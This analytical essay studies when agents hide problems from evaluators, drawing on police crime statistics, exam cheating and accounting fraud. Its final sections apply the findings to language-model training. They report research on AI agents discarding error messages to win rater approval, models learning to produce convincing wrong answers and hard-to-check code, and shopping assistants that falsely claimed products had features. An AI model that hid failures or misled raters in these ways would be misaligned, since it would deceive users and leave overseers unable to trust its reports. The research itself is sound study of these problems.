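The department's internal affairs investigation is harder to dismiss as partisan. Its 554-page report found that officials had reclassified thefts, burglaries and assaults across all seven districts. Some altered dozens of reports and others hundreds (The Washington Times, 2026). Thirteen officials faced possible dismissal. According to NOTUS's *Inspection Finds 'Systemic Breakdown' in D.C Police's Crime Reporting*, the investigators blamed the pressure under Smith but did not find that she had personally ordered anyone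 to misclassify a crime. Smith has repeatedly denied manipulating statistics.

### The review unit that nobody replaced

At the mayor's request, the D.C. Office of the Inspector General examined why the department had not caught the problem itself. Its report, *The Metropolitan Police Department's Crime Data Reporting Processes and Data Reliability Controls*, published on 28 July 2026, found a "prolonged, systemic breakdown" of the department's controls between 2015 and 2025.

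The department once had a Staff Review Unit, in which civilians and officers on limited duty checked whether the offence named on each report matched the events it described. They worked outside the patrol chain of command and could send a report back for correction. If officers disagreed with them about a classification, a coordinator in the unit made the final decision. The department closed the unit without replacing it around 2013, when it changed its records system. Written orders still assigned work to the unit for more than a decade after that.

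After that, the district commanders and their supervisors were responsible for checking the figures that measured their own performance. Authorised users of the current records system could change the offence on an approved report without a second approval or notice to the reporting officer. The system logged these edits, but no unit routinely read the logs. The department's risk managers had never examined the accuracy of crime reporting. Interviewees described supervisors influencing classifications "to align with anticipated or desired crime trends", and said they had no reliable way to report wrongdoing anonymously.

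In August 2025, a police supervisor told an emergency dispatcher to log three calls under a single case number, apparently believing they concerned the same event. The mistake came to light by luck, when the dispatcher asked for clarification and the calls turned out to be about three separate burglaries. Staff said such mix-ups were uncommon, but the department had no procedure that would have caught this one.

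The inspector general assessed these controls but did not test whether the published figures were accurate. Weak controls make hiding easier, but we can't tell from them how much hiding took place. The controls had also been weak for about ten years before crime began to fall in 2023, so their weakness alone can't explain the fall.

The department agreed to all five recommendations and began setting up a new office to audit reports, which it expected to be fully working by the start of 2027. The office will be separate from patrol and independent of the district commanders. But it will be part of the police chief's executive office, and the public judges the chief by the crime figures, so the department's interest in good numbers could still influence the audits.

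The department refused one part of the advice, to compare emergency calls with the crime reports that followed. It argued that call operators use broad categories and aren't trained in criminal law, so differences are normal. The Office of the Inspector General replied that it wanted only a periodic comparison, to find reports that officers had wrongly changed or never written. An audit that begins with written reports can't find a crime that has no report. Another agency keeps the call records, so they could provide the record of complaints outside police control that Campbell found missing in the police departments he described.

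### How much of Washington's fall in crime was real

Hidden crimes affect a trend only if the share that police hide changes. Suppose true crime falls by 20%, from 1,000 offences to 800. If police hide 10% in both years, they publish 900 and then 720, also a 20% drop. If the hidden share grows from 10% to 20%, they publish 900 and then 640, which overstates the drop as about 29%. None of the published reports estimates the hidden share in either year.

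Homicides offer a partial check on police figures because they are the hardest crimes to hide. A killing leaves a body, a death certificate and usually a family asking questions, and hospitals and newspapers keep their own counts. Jeff Asher, a crime analyst whose firm compiles figures from police departments nationwide, told FactCheck.org for *Assessing Claims About the Reliability of D.C. Crime Data* (2025) that Washington's murder figures were "very reliable". They nearly matched the FBI's, and their trend closely followed those in the Gun Violence Archive, which keeps its own count of shootings, and in the city health department's data on firearm injuries. But he thought the police department's public website probably overstated the fall in overall crime. He also doubted that one district commander could be responsible, since robberies had fallen by similar amounts across the city.

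Police recorded 32% fewer homicides in 2024 than in 2023, and 27% fewer assaults with a dangerous weapon. If downgrading had produced most of the fall in these assaults, we would expect them to have fallen much more than homicides, but they fell less. This is only a rough test, because homicides are few enough for the count to swing from year to year, and police could have hidden some assaults during a real decline. Still, both the health data and the homicide figures fit a large real fall in violence better than one invented by police.

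Agreement with the FBI's figures is weaker support, because the FBI gets them from the same police. The Council on Criminal Justice, a research organisation, leaves out a city's figures for an offence if they differ from the FBI's by 25%. In mid-2025 it kept the aggravated assault figures of only 23 of its 42 cities. This test can find inconsistent records, but a robbery that an officer never wrote down is missing from both counts. Honest counts can also differ. For 2025, Washington's police listed 126 homicides and the FBI's system listed 116. The Office of the Inspector General considers both correct, because the two systems use different counting rules.

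Homicide figures also have limits, starting with the fact that they don't measure burglary or theft. Carr and Doleac (2016) note that researchers who study gun violence rely on homicides to avoid the problem of unreported crimes, but most shots don't kill anyone, and better medical care saves some victims who would otherwise have died. Police can also manipulate homicide figures. Eckhouse cites journalists who found that Chicago police had classified suspicious deaths as "noncriminal death investigations", including the death of a woman whose naked body was found in an abandoned warehouse with signs that someone had gagged her and tied her to a chair.

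For those crimes, the best check is a victim survey, in which interviewers ask a random sample of people what has happened to them in the past year and whether they told the police. Survey staff then classify the answers, and they have nothing to gain from a lower total. The survey also counts crimes that victims never reported. It misses murders and crimes against businesses and people without a home, and it gives poor estimates of rare offences. The American national survey is too small to give reliable yearly figures for a single city of Washington's size. A long-running survey in England and Wales has let researchers follow the gap between actual and recorded crime for decades.

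### England and Wales: auditing from the first call

In 2002, police forces in England and Wales adopted a common rule that they had to record a reported crime if it had probably taken place and there was no credible evidence to the contrary. Until 2007, outside auditors regularly checked whether forces followed it. Over the five years to 2011–12, recorded crime fell by 33%, but the estimate for comparable offences from the Crime Survey for England and Wales fell by only 17%. The Office for National Statistics, which published the comparison in 2013, suggested that police were recording a shrinking share of the crimes reported to them.

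Later that year a London police constable, James Patrick, told a parliamentary committee that officers were downgrading and dismissing crimes to meet targets. In January 2014 the statistics regulator withdrew the "National Statistics" mark, its guarantee of quality, from the police figures but not from the victim survey.

The national police inspectorate then checked all 43 forces. Its inspectors began with records of calls and other first contacts, decided which the police should have recorded as crimes, and looked for the matching crime records. Washington's police had declined to make this kind of comparison. In *Crime-recording: making the victim count*, published in November 2014, the inspectorate estimated that forces had failed to record 19% of reported crimes, or more than 800,000 a year. The estimates were 26% for reported sexual offences and 33% for reported violence.

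The inspectors also reviewed 3,246 decisions to cancel a recorded crime, the English equivalent of declaring it unfounded. They judged 664 of these decisions wrong, including more than 200 in rape cases. The inspectorate attributed much of the failure to poor supervision and officers who didn't know the rules, so the 19% does not measure deliberate hiding. But about two in five of the staff who made recording decisions told the inspectorate that performance targets or other pressures were distorting those decisions.

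The inspectorate began a new round of checks in 2016 and published a grade for each force. By the regulator's 2024 review, the estimated share of reported crimes that police recorded had risen from about 80% to 92%. Some forces slipped back. In December 2020 the inspectorate found that Greater Manchester Police had failed to record about 80,000 crimes in a year. These inspections had consequences, unlike the integrity scores that Indonesia sent to its schools. The government placed the Manchester force under special supervision, and its chief constable resigned.

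Better recording made the police figures look worse. Recorded violence more than doubled between 2013–14 and 2019–20, while the survey showed no increase. The inspections can explain only part of this rise. If police had gone from recording 67% of reported violence to recording all of it, the count would have risen by about half. The rest came from other changes, such as counting new offences and more victims coming forward.

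Without the survey, this would have looked like a wave of violence, and the forces that had improved their recording most might have taken the most blame. Washington's police would face the same problem if they began publishing the offences now missing from their daily figures. One of the commanders said these offences could count as violent crimes, but added, "I don't think anybody has wanted to be in the seat" when the totals went up.

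## When hiding wins: the conditions the human cases support

In most of these cases several things changed at once. Romania brought in cameras, harsher penalties and prosecutions within about a year, and cheating fell, but it is hard to say how much each change contributed. A police force in Pakistan is a useful case because the pressure for good figures and the visibility of the records changed at different times.

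Ahmed, Latif and Vyborny (2021), in *The unintended consequences of accountability*, studied Lahore, where a receptionist at the police station logs each complaint before an officer decides whether to register it as a crime. The law requires officers to register serious complaints, yet they left 74% of reported violent crimes and 67% of other reported crimes unregistered. In 2018 an election brought a new party to power. Its politicians could do most to help or harm officers' careers in the areas where it had won most votes. Where this pressure rose, officers registered about 6% fewer crimes for an average increase, and they recorded more thefts as lost property, which does not count as a crime. Staffing and response times stayed the same, so better policing is an unlikely explanation. As stations began using the complaints database, registered crimes rose by a third and political pressure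 made less difference.

The table ranks six candidate conditions from the best supported to the least, with the most informative change for each.

| Condition that favours hiding | Term in the simple model | What varied | What happened | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The measured party makes or can alter the record | c | Some New York schools sent exam papers to outside markers | Lifting of near misses fell from 17% to 0.4% there and stayed at 12–13% elsewhere | The state had banned re-marking a year earlier, for all schools |
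| Detection is rare, late or based on the same record | d and F | Some Romanian counties installed cameras first | Pupils' chance of passing fell by 9.5 points | Prosecutions and penalties, nationwide |
| Hiding is cheap for the score it buys | c, relative to the reward | New York's pass mark of 55 lost its value | Teachers lifted far fewer papers to 55 | The 65 mark became more important |
| An honest report earns nothing or brings punishment | r | Political pressure on Lahore's police | Officers registered about 6% fewer crimes | Rewards for good figures probably rose too |
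| A fix is unlikely to work before the measurement date | s | Texas schools faced targets of different difficulty | Pupils gained at schools avoiding the lowest rating, but not at schools seeking a better one | Exempting weak pupils paid off more at the second group |
| Whoever hides the problem does not bear its return | None, because the agent chooses only once | No case varied it alone | – | – |

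### Control of the record

The best evidence concerns who records the outcome, and most of it doesn't depend on catching anyone cheating. In June 2012, 164 of New York City's 330 high schools sent papers to outside markers. Officials used no formula to select these schools, and Dee and colleagues found no significant difference between their earlier exam results and those of the other schools. Both groups were under the same ban on re-marking, so the ban can't explain why score inflation stopped in one group and continued in the other. Scores also fell in Indonesia when software took over the marking, and in the Indian experiment that assigned tablets at random, although an official was also in the room in the Indian case.

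People do not always hide problems when they control the record. Most Chicago teachers handled answer sheets without altering them. New York's schools all worked under the same rules, but the share of scores just below a cutoff that they raised varied widely, from 24% at a school near the bottom of the range to 56% at one near the top.

A second record isn't always enough to prevent hiding either. Officers in Lahore left most complaints unregistered even though a receptionist had logged them. Someone also has to compare the two records and act on the difference.

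### Detection that leads to a loss

Detection and penalties each did little alone. Indonesia's integrity scores carried no penalty, and Moldova announced penalties before it had cameras.

The kind of check matters too. Ahmed and colleagues summarise an experiment by Banerjee and colleagues with police in Rajasthan, India. The threat of visits from decoys posing as citizens reporting a crime made officers register complaints. Placing community observers in stations had no similar effect. One likely reason is that whoever sends a decoy knows what the police record should contain, while an observer sees only what happens in the room.

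Late detection probably works like a lower d, since a commander may have left the post before anyone finds the missing burglaries. None of the cases isolates the effect of delay.

### Cheap points near a cut-off

New York's exams give unusually detailed evidence on how the effort of hiding a problem affects whether people hide it, because the effort needed to raise a paper's score depended on the exam's format. In English, one extra point on an essay usually added four points to the final score, so a paper at 61 to 64 needed one change to reach 65, while a paper at 60 needed two. Judging by which scores were missing from the results, teachers were much less willing to raise the papers at 60. This comparison is cleaner than one between subjects because the same teachers marked all these papers under the same rules.

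Multiple-choice answers are harder to adjust than essay marks. On the June 2001 chemistry exam, which was entirely multiple choice, teachers still lifted some papers, but significantly fewer than on similar exams. This is only one exam. The value of the score also mattered. Teachers did only a little lifting at 75 and 85, marks that some colleges and courses used but no diploma depended on.

The theoretical model in *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) gives a similar result. In it, people close to a threshold choose manipulation, which takes little effort but may fail, over improvement, which is certain to work but takes a lot of effort. People further away have less to gain from a small boost.

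### Bad news, hard problems and delayed costs

Lahore's politicians raised the penalty for officers who recorded crimes honestly, and CompStat did much the same for American police commanders. In both places, more crimes were left out of the count. But such pressure usually raises the reward for a good figure as well as the penalty for a bad one, so we can't tell from these cases whether the cause was a low r or high stakes in general. High stakes can be enough, as in a Mexican programme, cited by Berkhout and colleagues, that paid pupils and teachers for test scores. The share of exams with suspicious answers rose from 7% to 32% in two years. New York is the main counterexample, since neither school ratings nor staff bonuses increased lifting there.

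None of these governments tried rewarding honest reports of bad news, so the claim that a higher r reduces hiding rests on theory. The value of r also depends on other agents as well as the evaluator. Honest Indonesian pupils and honest firms both lost more when others around them hid problems, and a single-agent model leaves out this effect.

Evidence that hard problems encourage hiding comes from a range of settings, but it is confounded. In Chicago, weak classes were harder to improve, but they were also the ones at risk from the probation rule, so a low s coincided with a large reward for a better score. Teacher attendance in India improved under cameras while Indonesian exam scores did not recover, but turning up for work and teaching mathematics differ in many ways besides s. The simple model still gives good reason to take the condition seriously.

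Delayed consequences are the condition with the weakest support. A Chicago teacher's pupils usually had another teacher by the next exam, whereas a manager who reported next quarter's earnings early started that quarter with a shortfall. Managers did it anyway, and the shortfall then gave them a reason to move more earnings forward. Expecting consequences later may discourage people from hiding a problem at first, but make them more likely to hide again once they have started.

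Among the firms that Cohen and colleagues studied, those whose executives held more unexercised stock options used more accounting manipulation to raise earnings, and those granting more new options used less. An executive with old options can cash them in before the accounts are corrected. An executive receiving new options usually benefits from a low share price on the grant date, because that is the price at which they can later buy shares. The pattern fits people hiding losses when they gain from it and others bear the correction, but the size of the gain alone could explain it.

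### What replaces a blocked method

Blocking one way of hiding doesn't determine what the agent does next. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) works through the case of a lender that scores applicants on income, a credential and the assets they say they own. A loan is worth 1 to the applicant. Someone caught faking loses the loan and pays a further penalty of 1, for a total loss of 2.

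An applicant who falls just short can pass honestly by earning the credential, at a cost of 0.6. Inflating income costs 0.3 and inflating assets 0.2, before any risk. What happens next depends on the lender's checks:

- If the lender catches 5% of fakes, the risk adds 0.1 to each, and the applicant inflates assets at a total cost of 0.3.
- If it catches 40% of both kinds, the fakes cost 1.1 and 1.0, and the applicant earns the credential.
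- If it catches 40% of inflated assets but still only 5% of inflated incomes, the applicant lies about income, at a cost of 0.4.
- If it catches 50% of both kinds and every honest route costs more than 1, the applicant gives up.

The agent chooses the option that burdens it least, counting the risk. It fixes the problem when it has the means to and when fixing would burden it less than any remaining way to fake the result. It does not weigh harm to other people, so a manager who can no longer adjust the accounts may cancel useful research.

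Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's rule for stopping a fake matches the simple model's rule when the fix always works. The expected loss from detection must at least equal what the fake saves compared with the cheapest honest route, or with giving up if no honest route is worth taking. Inflating assets saves 0.4 here, so catching 20% of cases is enough to stop it, and for income 15% is enough. Checking also leads to false accusations against some honest people, so in their model the best level of checking is the lowest one that stops the faking. Only the product of the detection probability and the penalty affects the applicant, but a lender that loses nothing from false accusations will prefer rare checks with severe penalties, while a planner who cares about the accused will prefer frequent checks with mild penalties.

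The human cases fit this reasoning loosely. Romania's exam cameras blocked pooled bribes but not private ones. Indonesia's computerized exams closed most routes to cheating at once and mainly lowered scores. For company accounts, *Earnings management in the short- and long-term post-regulation periods* contradicts Cohen and colleagues' finding that companies shifted to real earnings management.

Blocking a method in one place can reduce hiding elsewhere. Indonesian schools still using paper exams cheated less as neighbouring schools switched to computer-based ones. Berkhout and colleagues also cite an Italian study in which an outside monitor in one classroom reduced cheating in the school's other classrooms. A model with one agent and fixed costs can't produce this effect, because it depends on each person's cheating making cheating easier for others.

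### When a scoring rule can favour fixing

An evaluator who can't detect hiding may still be able to change what counts towards the score. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, ask when that is enough. In their model, an agent divides a fixed amount of effort among activities, and the evaluator sees only the resulting scores.

Suppose a student has ten hours to split between studying for an exam and cheating on it. Each hour of studying adds 2 marks and each hour of cheating adds 3, so ten hours of studying yields 20 marks and ten hours of cheating yields 30. If only the exam counts, no grading rule that rewards higher marks will make the student study.

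If the grade also includes homework, an hour of study adds 2 marks to the homework as well as 2 to the exam. An hour of cheating adds 3 marks to the exam only, and an hour of copying answers adds 3 to the homework only. When the exam and homework each count for half the grade, ten hours of study produce a grade of 20, while ten hours of cheating and copying produce 15, however the student divides them. Studying wins because it raises both marks, even though it raises each one more slowly. If the exam counts for 80% of the grade, spending all ten hours cheating on it produces 24, so cheating wins again. Studying is at least as good only when the exam counts for between one third and two thirds of the grade.

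The general test is whether gaming can reproduce the effect of an hour of honest effort in less than an hour. Here it takes 40 minutes on each piece of work, or 80 minutes in total, so the student saves no time by switching. If cheating and copying added 5 marks an hour instead of 3, the same marks would take 48 minutes. The student could use the remaining 12 minutes to raise them further, and no choice of weights would make honest effort worthwhile. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that some weighted sum of the scores will make the honest effort worthwhile whenever gaming can't reproduce its effect in less time. If gaming can, no rule will, as long as better scores never lower the grade.

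*Multi-Level Strategic Classification* (2026) cites a finding by Jin and colleagues that a rule can induce improvement only if some way of improving is more efficient than every way of gaming. The classroom example meets this condition if efficiency is measured in marks on the combined grade, since studying is the most efficient way to raise that grade.

The practical advice is to combine measures that a real improvement would raise together but an agent would have to fake separately. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's example, a restaurant can buy good reviews or pay people to check in, while better food brings in both praise and customers. The Indian bonus scheme, whose tests included unfamiliar questions, may have worked partly for this reason. But none of the human cases tested different weights on the measures, and the theory assumes that the evaluator knows how quickly each activity raises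 each score. The theory also excludes rules that count a suspiciously good result against someone, as Chicago's check for altered answers did.

Repeated tests can help in a similar way. *On classification of strategic agents who can both game and improve* (2022) describes a model by Harris and colleagues in which improvements carry over to later rounds and gaming does not, which lets the evaluator induce a wider range of good behaviour. If an hour of study adds 2 marks to each of three yearly exams, it is worth 6 marks, while an hour of cheating on one exam is worth 3. *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers* (2026) looks for conditions under which an agent that never games does better in the long run than one that never improves. An agent gets the full benefit of improving only if it is still there for the later rounds. A teacher whose pupils leave after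 a year gets credit for only 2 of the 6 marks, so the theory supports the condition about delayed costs more strongly than the human evidence does.

### The hiding that leaves no trace

Successful hiding is hard to study, which limits all the evidence. Suppose 100 firms hide losses clumsily and 100 hide them carefully, and investigators catch 50 of the clumsy firms and 5 of the careful ones. Of the 55 known cases, 50 will be clumsy. Anyone who studies the known cases will conclude that hiding is usually clumsy, even though half of the firms hid their losses carefully.

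Leaving out clerical errors, roughly 13% of large companies are known to have misstated their accounts in an average year. Dyck and colleagues estimate that including undetected cases raises this to 41%. Their correction estimates how many cases are missing but not what they look like. Official cases are also a selected group, because the SEC lacks the budget to pursue every fraud and uses its enforcement releases partly to attract attention.

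The bias affects some conditions more than others. Hiding near a cut-off leaves a visible bump in the scores, but raising a paper from 70 to 78 does not, so the evidence may exaggerate how much hiding concentrates at pass marks. Evidence on detection is hard to interpret for a different reason: fewer discovered cases can mean either less hiding or better hiding. The findings on control of the record are least affected. Researchers in New York and Indonesia compared all the scores before and after the change without having to identify individual cheats, so their estimates include careful hiding as long as the new system blocked it.

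Even Lahore's database includes only the complaints that reached the receptionist. Victims who gave up before reaching the desk, or whom an officer turned away at the door, appear in neither record.

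## What the conditions predict for learned reward models

Developers still train language models against learned reward models, often alongside checks that a program can run. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a training recipe from September, ends with a stage of this kind, and that stage produced the released model. Each of the six conditions that favoured hiding problems in firms, schools and police forces has a counterpart in such training, and each leads to a prediction that an experiment could refute.

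### Six predictions

The reward model sees only what the policy writes, unless developers add a second record, such as the result of running the code in an answer. If control of the record matters here as it did in New York, a policy trained on an independent check should produce fewer convincing wrong answers than the same policy trained on how its answers look. The prediction is wrong if both mislead people equally often.

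A rater who notices an error only lowers the answer's score, so F is zero unless developers add a penalty. The outcome then depends on d, which differs between kinds of error. Training should reduce the errors that raters look for and leave the ones they overlook. If both kinds declined at the same rate, the policy would simply be improving.

Leaving a failed test out of an answer takes no extra work, so c is close to zero if it measures only effort. But developers usually penalise the policy for drifting far from the model it started as, and this adds to c by making behaviour that the starting model rarely showed harder to learn. Hiding should therefore spread most where the starting model already did it fairly often. If it spread just as easily from a starting rate near zero, this account of c would be wrong.

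For an honest report, r is the reward model's score for an answer that admits failure or ignorance. Raters who want a solution will often prefer an answer that seems to contain one. Training on their choices should make admissions rarer, even when the policy has information that calls for one. If admissions stayed as common as before, that would count against this prediction.

On questions the policy can't answer, s is near zero. If none of its attempts is right, training can only reinforce admissions of failure or wrong answers, and it reinforces whichever looks best. The gap between how good the answers look and how good they are should therefore widen as tasks get harder for the policy. A gap of the same size on easy and impossible tasks would refute this prediction.

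An *episode*, the stretch of behaviour that earns one reward, usually ends when the policy finishes its answer. If a shopper buys a television on the policy's advice and finds a week later that it lacks a feature, the score doesn't change. Collecting ratings after the consequences are known should reduce hiding. None of the human cases varied this condition alone, so an experiment that did could isolate its effect.

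### How raters' beliefs enter the reward

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes what happens when raters see only part of an episode. In its main example, an agent installs software and the raters see only a log of messages. Installing the graphics drivers is worth 1. Installing CUDA, a toolkit for running programs on graphics chips, is worth another 10 if it works and −5 if it fails. The agent can also add an instruction that discards error messages but keeps success messages. The user dislikes hidden failures slightly more than visible ones, so a hidden failure is worth −6.

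Suppose the log includes the drivers but has nothing about CUDA. If the agent never tried to install CUDA, the run is worth 1. If it tried, failed and discarded the error, the run is worth 1 − 6 = −5. A rater who thinks these cases equally likely values the log at −2. A run with the error in its log is worth 1 − 5 = −4. The rater therefore prefers the log without CUDA and, under the standard logistic choice formula, picks it about 88% of the time.

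The reward model learns from these choices as though the raters had seen everything. With enough comparisons, it gives each run the value that the raters imagined, which depends on what they believe about silent logs. A hidden failure therefore gets −2 instead of −5.

The table shows the average value of each option once the drivers are in place. "Suspicion" is the probability the rater assigns to a silent log hiding a failure.

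| Agent's choice | True value (50% chance of success) | Value to a rater with 50% suspicion | True value (10% chance of success) | Value to a rater with 90% suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after the drivers | 1.0 | −2.0 | 1.0 | −4.4 |
| Try CUDA, errors visible | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Try CUDA, errors discarded | 3.0 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

When CUDA installation succeeds half the time, the agent should attempt it and leave errors visible. Training instead favours discarding the errors, because that scores 4.5 and leaving them visible scores 3.5. More suspicion that a silent log hides a failure corrects this. When that suspicion exceeds five-sixths (about 83%), a silent log looks worse than an error message. If the penalty for a hidden failure were 10 instead of 6, any suspicion above 50% would be enough.

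A suspicious rater still can't tell which silent logs hid a failure, so it marks all of them down, including those of an agent that sensibly stopped. When CUDA has only a 10% chance of installing, stopping is the right choice, but a very suspicious rater values it at −4.4. Training then favours an attempt that will probably fail, because its visible error shows that the agent hid nothing. In this example, no level of suspicion makes training favour stopping when the chance of success is above zero but below one in three. This is because suspicion lowers the score for stopping in every run, but lowers the score for a concealed attempt only in the runs that fail.

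### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues measure how far raters misjudge a policy in each direction. Overestimation is the average amount by which raters' estimate of a run's value exceeds its true value, counting zero for runs they don't overvalue. Underestimation is the average shortfall, calculated the same way. A policy shows *deceptive inflation* relative to another if raters overestimate it more and rate it higher. It shows *overjustification* if raters underestimate it less but its true value is lower.

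Discarding CUDA errors is deceptive inflation at 50% suspicion. Half the runs fail and raters overvalue each failed run by 3, so the average overestimation is 1.5. The visible but hopeless attempt is overjustification, because it removes an underestimation of 5.4 but lowers the true value from 1 to −2.5. Lang and colleagues compare overjustification to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting detailing last week's work, leaving no time to plan the next steps.

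The theorem compares a policy that the raters value most but that is not truly best with one that is truly best but that they value less. The first must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, because a policy's value to the raters equals its true value, plus overestimation, minus underestimation. If the first policy looks better than the second but is worse, it must have more overestimation, less underestimation or both.

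The theorem assumes that each state of the computer always produces the same log entry. It also assumes that raters choose according to their estimates of total value, with some randomness, and that training has unlimited comparisons and finds the best policy for the reward it learns. The raters' beliefs do not adjust as the policy changes. If raters knew the policy exactly and reasoned perfectly, their estimates would be right on average and the problem would disappear, but Lang and colleagues consider such raters unrealistic.

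Deceptive inflation corresponds closely to hiding, though it doesn't require the agent to intend anything. In overjustification, by contrast, the rater learns the truth, but the agent gives up too much task performance to reveal it. The theorem sorts failures into these two kinds but doesn't estimate how often real training produces either.

### Modelling what the rater cannot see

The problem arises partly because standard RLHF assumes that raters see everything. Lang and colleagues gave the learning system an accurate description of what a simulated rater believed on seeing each log. With this correction, the system chose the right action in three of four test cases where standard training had chosen the wrong one.

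Two of those cases involved installing Python and then NumPy, a library for numerical work. A successful NumPy installation ordinarily leaves no message, so the log looks the same as if the agent had skipped it. The agent can also request a long, detailed log, which the user would rather not read. With a 50% chance of success, standard training produces an agent that skips NumPy if the rater's trust that a silent log means success is above 30%, and one that requests the long log if it is below. No level of trust leads to the ordinary installation, which is what the user wants.

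The corrected version gets this right because it can work backwards from the rater's average. Suppose a rater values the silent log at 5.5 and thinks there is a 90% chance that NumPy is installed. If comparisons of other logs show that stopping after Python is worth 1, a successful installation must be worth 6, since 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 1 = 5.5.

This method can't fully recover the raters' values in the CUDA example, because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent would have discarded an error. If raters think the two cases equally likely, their choices reveal only the average value of success across them, however many times they compare the same logs. A value of 10 for both cases fits every comparison, but so does 0 for success when errors would have stayed visible and 20 for success when they would have been discarded. A system that learns the second pair of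 values will hide failures even if it has a perfect description of the rater.

Nobody has a perfect description of a real rater, either. Lang and colleagues prove that, where no such gap remains, small mistakes about the raters' beliefs cause only small mistakes in the inferred values. But the mistakes about beliefs may not be small. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that many ratings don't express a settled opinion. In their data, removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. If raters make up their answers on the spot, there is little for a model of their beliefs to describe.

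Showing raters more of the episode avoids the need to guess their beliefs. Lang and colleagues suggest combining a few expensive ratings based on full information with many cheap ones based on partial information. They would also like raters to be able to ask the system about the parts of the episode they couldn't see, but no one yet knows how to guarantee truthful answers.

### When the evaluation covers only some qualities

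Partial observation can also lead an agent to neglect work without hiding anything. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of divided effort to AI systems. An output has several qualities, the evaluation covers only some of them, and the agent has limited effort to divide. A share λ of its motivation comes from the evaluation and the rest from the designer's real goals, which training has partly instilled. If a quality has true importance w and the evaluation gives it weight r, the agent acts as if its weight were:

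- λr + (1 − λ)w for a quality that the evaluation covers
- (1 − λ)w for one that it doesn't.

Suppose clarity and accuracy are equally important, but the evaluation covers only clarity. With w = r = 1 and λ = 0.5, the agent gives clarity a weight of 1 and accuracy a weight of 0.5. If each quality rises with the square root of the effort spent on it, the agent spends 80% of its effort on clarity and 20% on accuracy. An even split would be best, and the output loses about 5% of its possible value. At λ = 0.9, accuracy gets 1% of the effort and the loss is 23%.

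Wang and Huang prove that an agent never puts more than the ideal effort into qualities that its evaluation doesn't cover, and that some value is always lost. They say that no alignment researcher should deny their starting assumptions, but the central one, that an evaluation always covers fewer qualities than matter, needs more support. They argue that a reward model with a single score covers only one quality, however much input it receives. But a single score can depend on many qualities, so the number of scores doesn't determine what an evaluation misses. If a score equalled clarity plus accuracy, for example, an agent maximising it would divide its effort evenly between the two, and no value would be lost.

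A better test is whether two outputs of different value get the same score. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, give the example of a valid proof and a fabricated argument that a flawed reward model scores equally. Real reward models surely make some errors of this kind, but finding out how many requires measurement.

Wang and Huang also argue that the problem steadily worsens as agents get more tools. Each tool adds a quality to check, and so does each pair of tools that work together. If every pair counts, 20 tools involve 210 qualities and 100 tools involve 5,050. Developers who can run only three checks per tool cover 29% of the qualities with 20 tools and 6% with 100.

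From this they conclude that reward hacking becomes more severe without limit. The proof assumes that distortion always grows as coverage falls, which their first result doesn't establish. With the weights and square-root returns of the earlier example, the agent loses about 6% of the possible value with 20 tools but only about 2% with 100, because an evaluation that covers almost nothing draws little effort away from everything else. Agents with many tools may well be harder to evaluate, but this argument doesn't prove that they waste a growing share of their effort.

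The proved results concern score-specific effort. Hiding appears only in two conjectures, in which an agent above some level of capability starts putting effort into making its output harder to evaluate.

### Approval and correctness in 2024

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training raises people's approval more than correctness. They used two small models with about seven billion parameters each, one that answered questions about long passages and argued for its answer, and another that wrote programs. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer or ten to judge a program, and earned more for judging correctly.

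| Task and training reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs approved before RLHF | Wrong outputs approved after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained on general chatbot preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, reward model trained on judgements of similar answers | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they had not become careless. Wrong answers came with more consistent arguments and more believable invented evidence.

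The changes in the errors largely matched the prediction about detection. Evaluators often began by looking for common mistakes, such as reading past the end of a list, and the trained model made fewer of these. Its incorrect programs were also harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. One of them passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests, compared with 58.3% for the untrained model's attempt at the same problem. If such code counts as making evaluation harder, its appearance in quite weak models is some evidence against Wang and Huang's conjecture of a high threshold.

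Wen and colleagues also trained models on the true measure of correctness. These models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This supports the prediction about control of the record, because the task stayed the same and only the source of the reward changed.

The programming result is less informative about learned reward models because the experiment didn't use one. There were too few human judgements to train one, so the reward was based on passing the two easiest tests. This reward agreed with the evaluators almost as well as they agreed with each other, but a fixed test is easier to exploit than a judgement of the whole program.

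### What researchers have measured since

Later experiments tested the effect of delayed consequences. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained shopping assistants that could see the features of three products, while the customer could see at most their prices. A language model played the customer and, under ordinary RLHF, rated the assistant straight after the conversation. Satisfaction rose during training, while the real benefit to the customer fell below zero. In one case, the assistant claimed that two televisions had the 8K resolution the customer wanted, when neither did.

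The alternative was to simulate the purchase and show the rater how it turned out before asking for a rating. Exaggeration then did little to raise the rating, because the outcome depended on the actual product. In a study with 200 people, both kinds of assistant got almost the same immediate rating, 3.74 out of 5 for ordinary RLHF and 3.69 for the alternative. Once people learned whether their purchase met their needs, the rating for ordinary RLHF fell to 2.65, while the rating for the alternative was 3.71. Among buyers, 64% regretted their purchase after using the ordinary RLHF assistant, compared with 23% after using the alternative.

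This is the most direct evidence that delayed consequences encourage hiding, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the delay. Seeing the outcome also gave raters new information, which improved detection. An experiment that delayed the rating without revealing anything new could separate the two effects.

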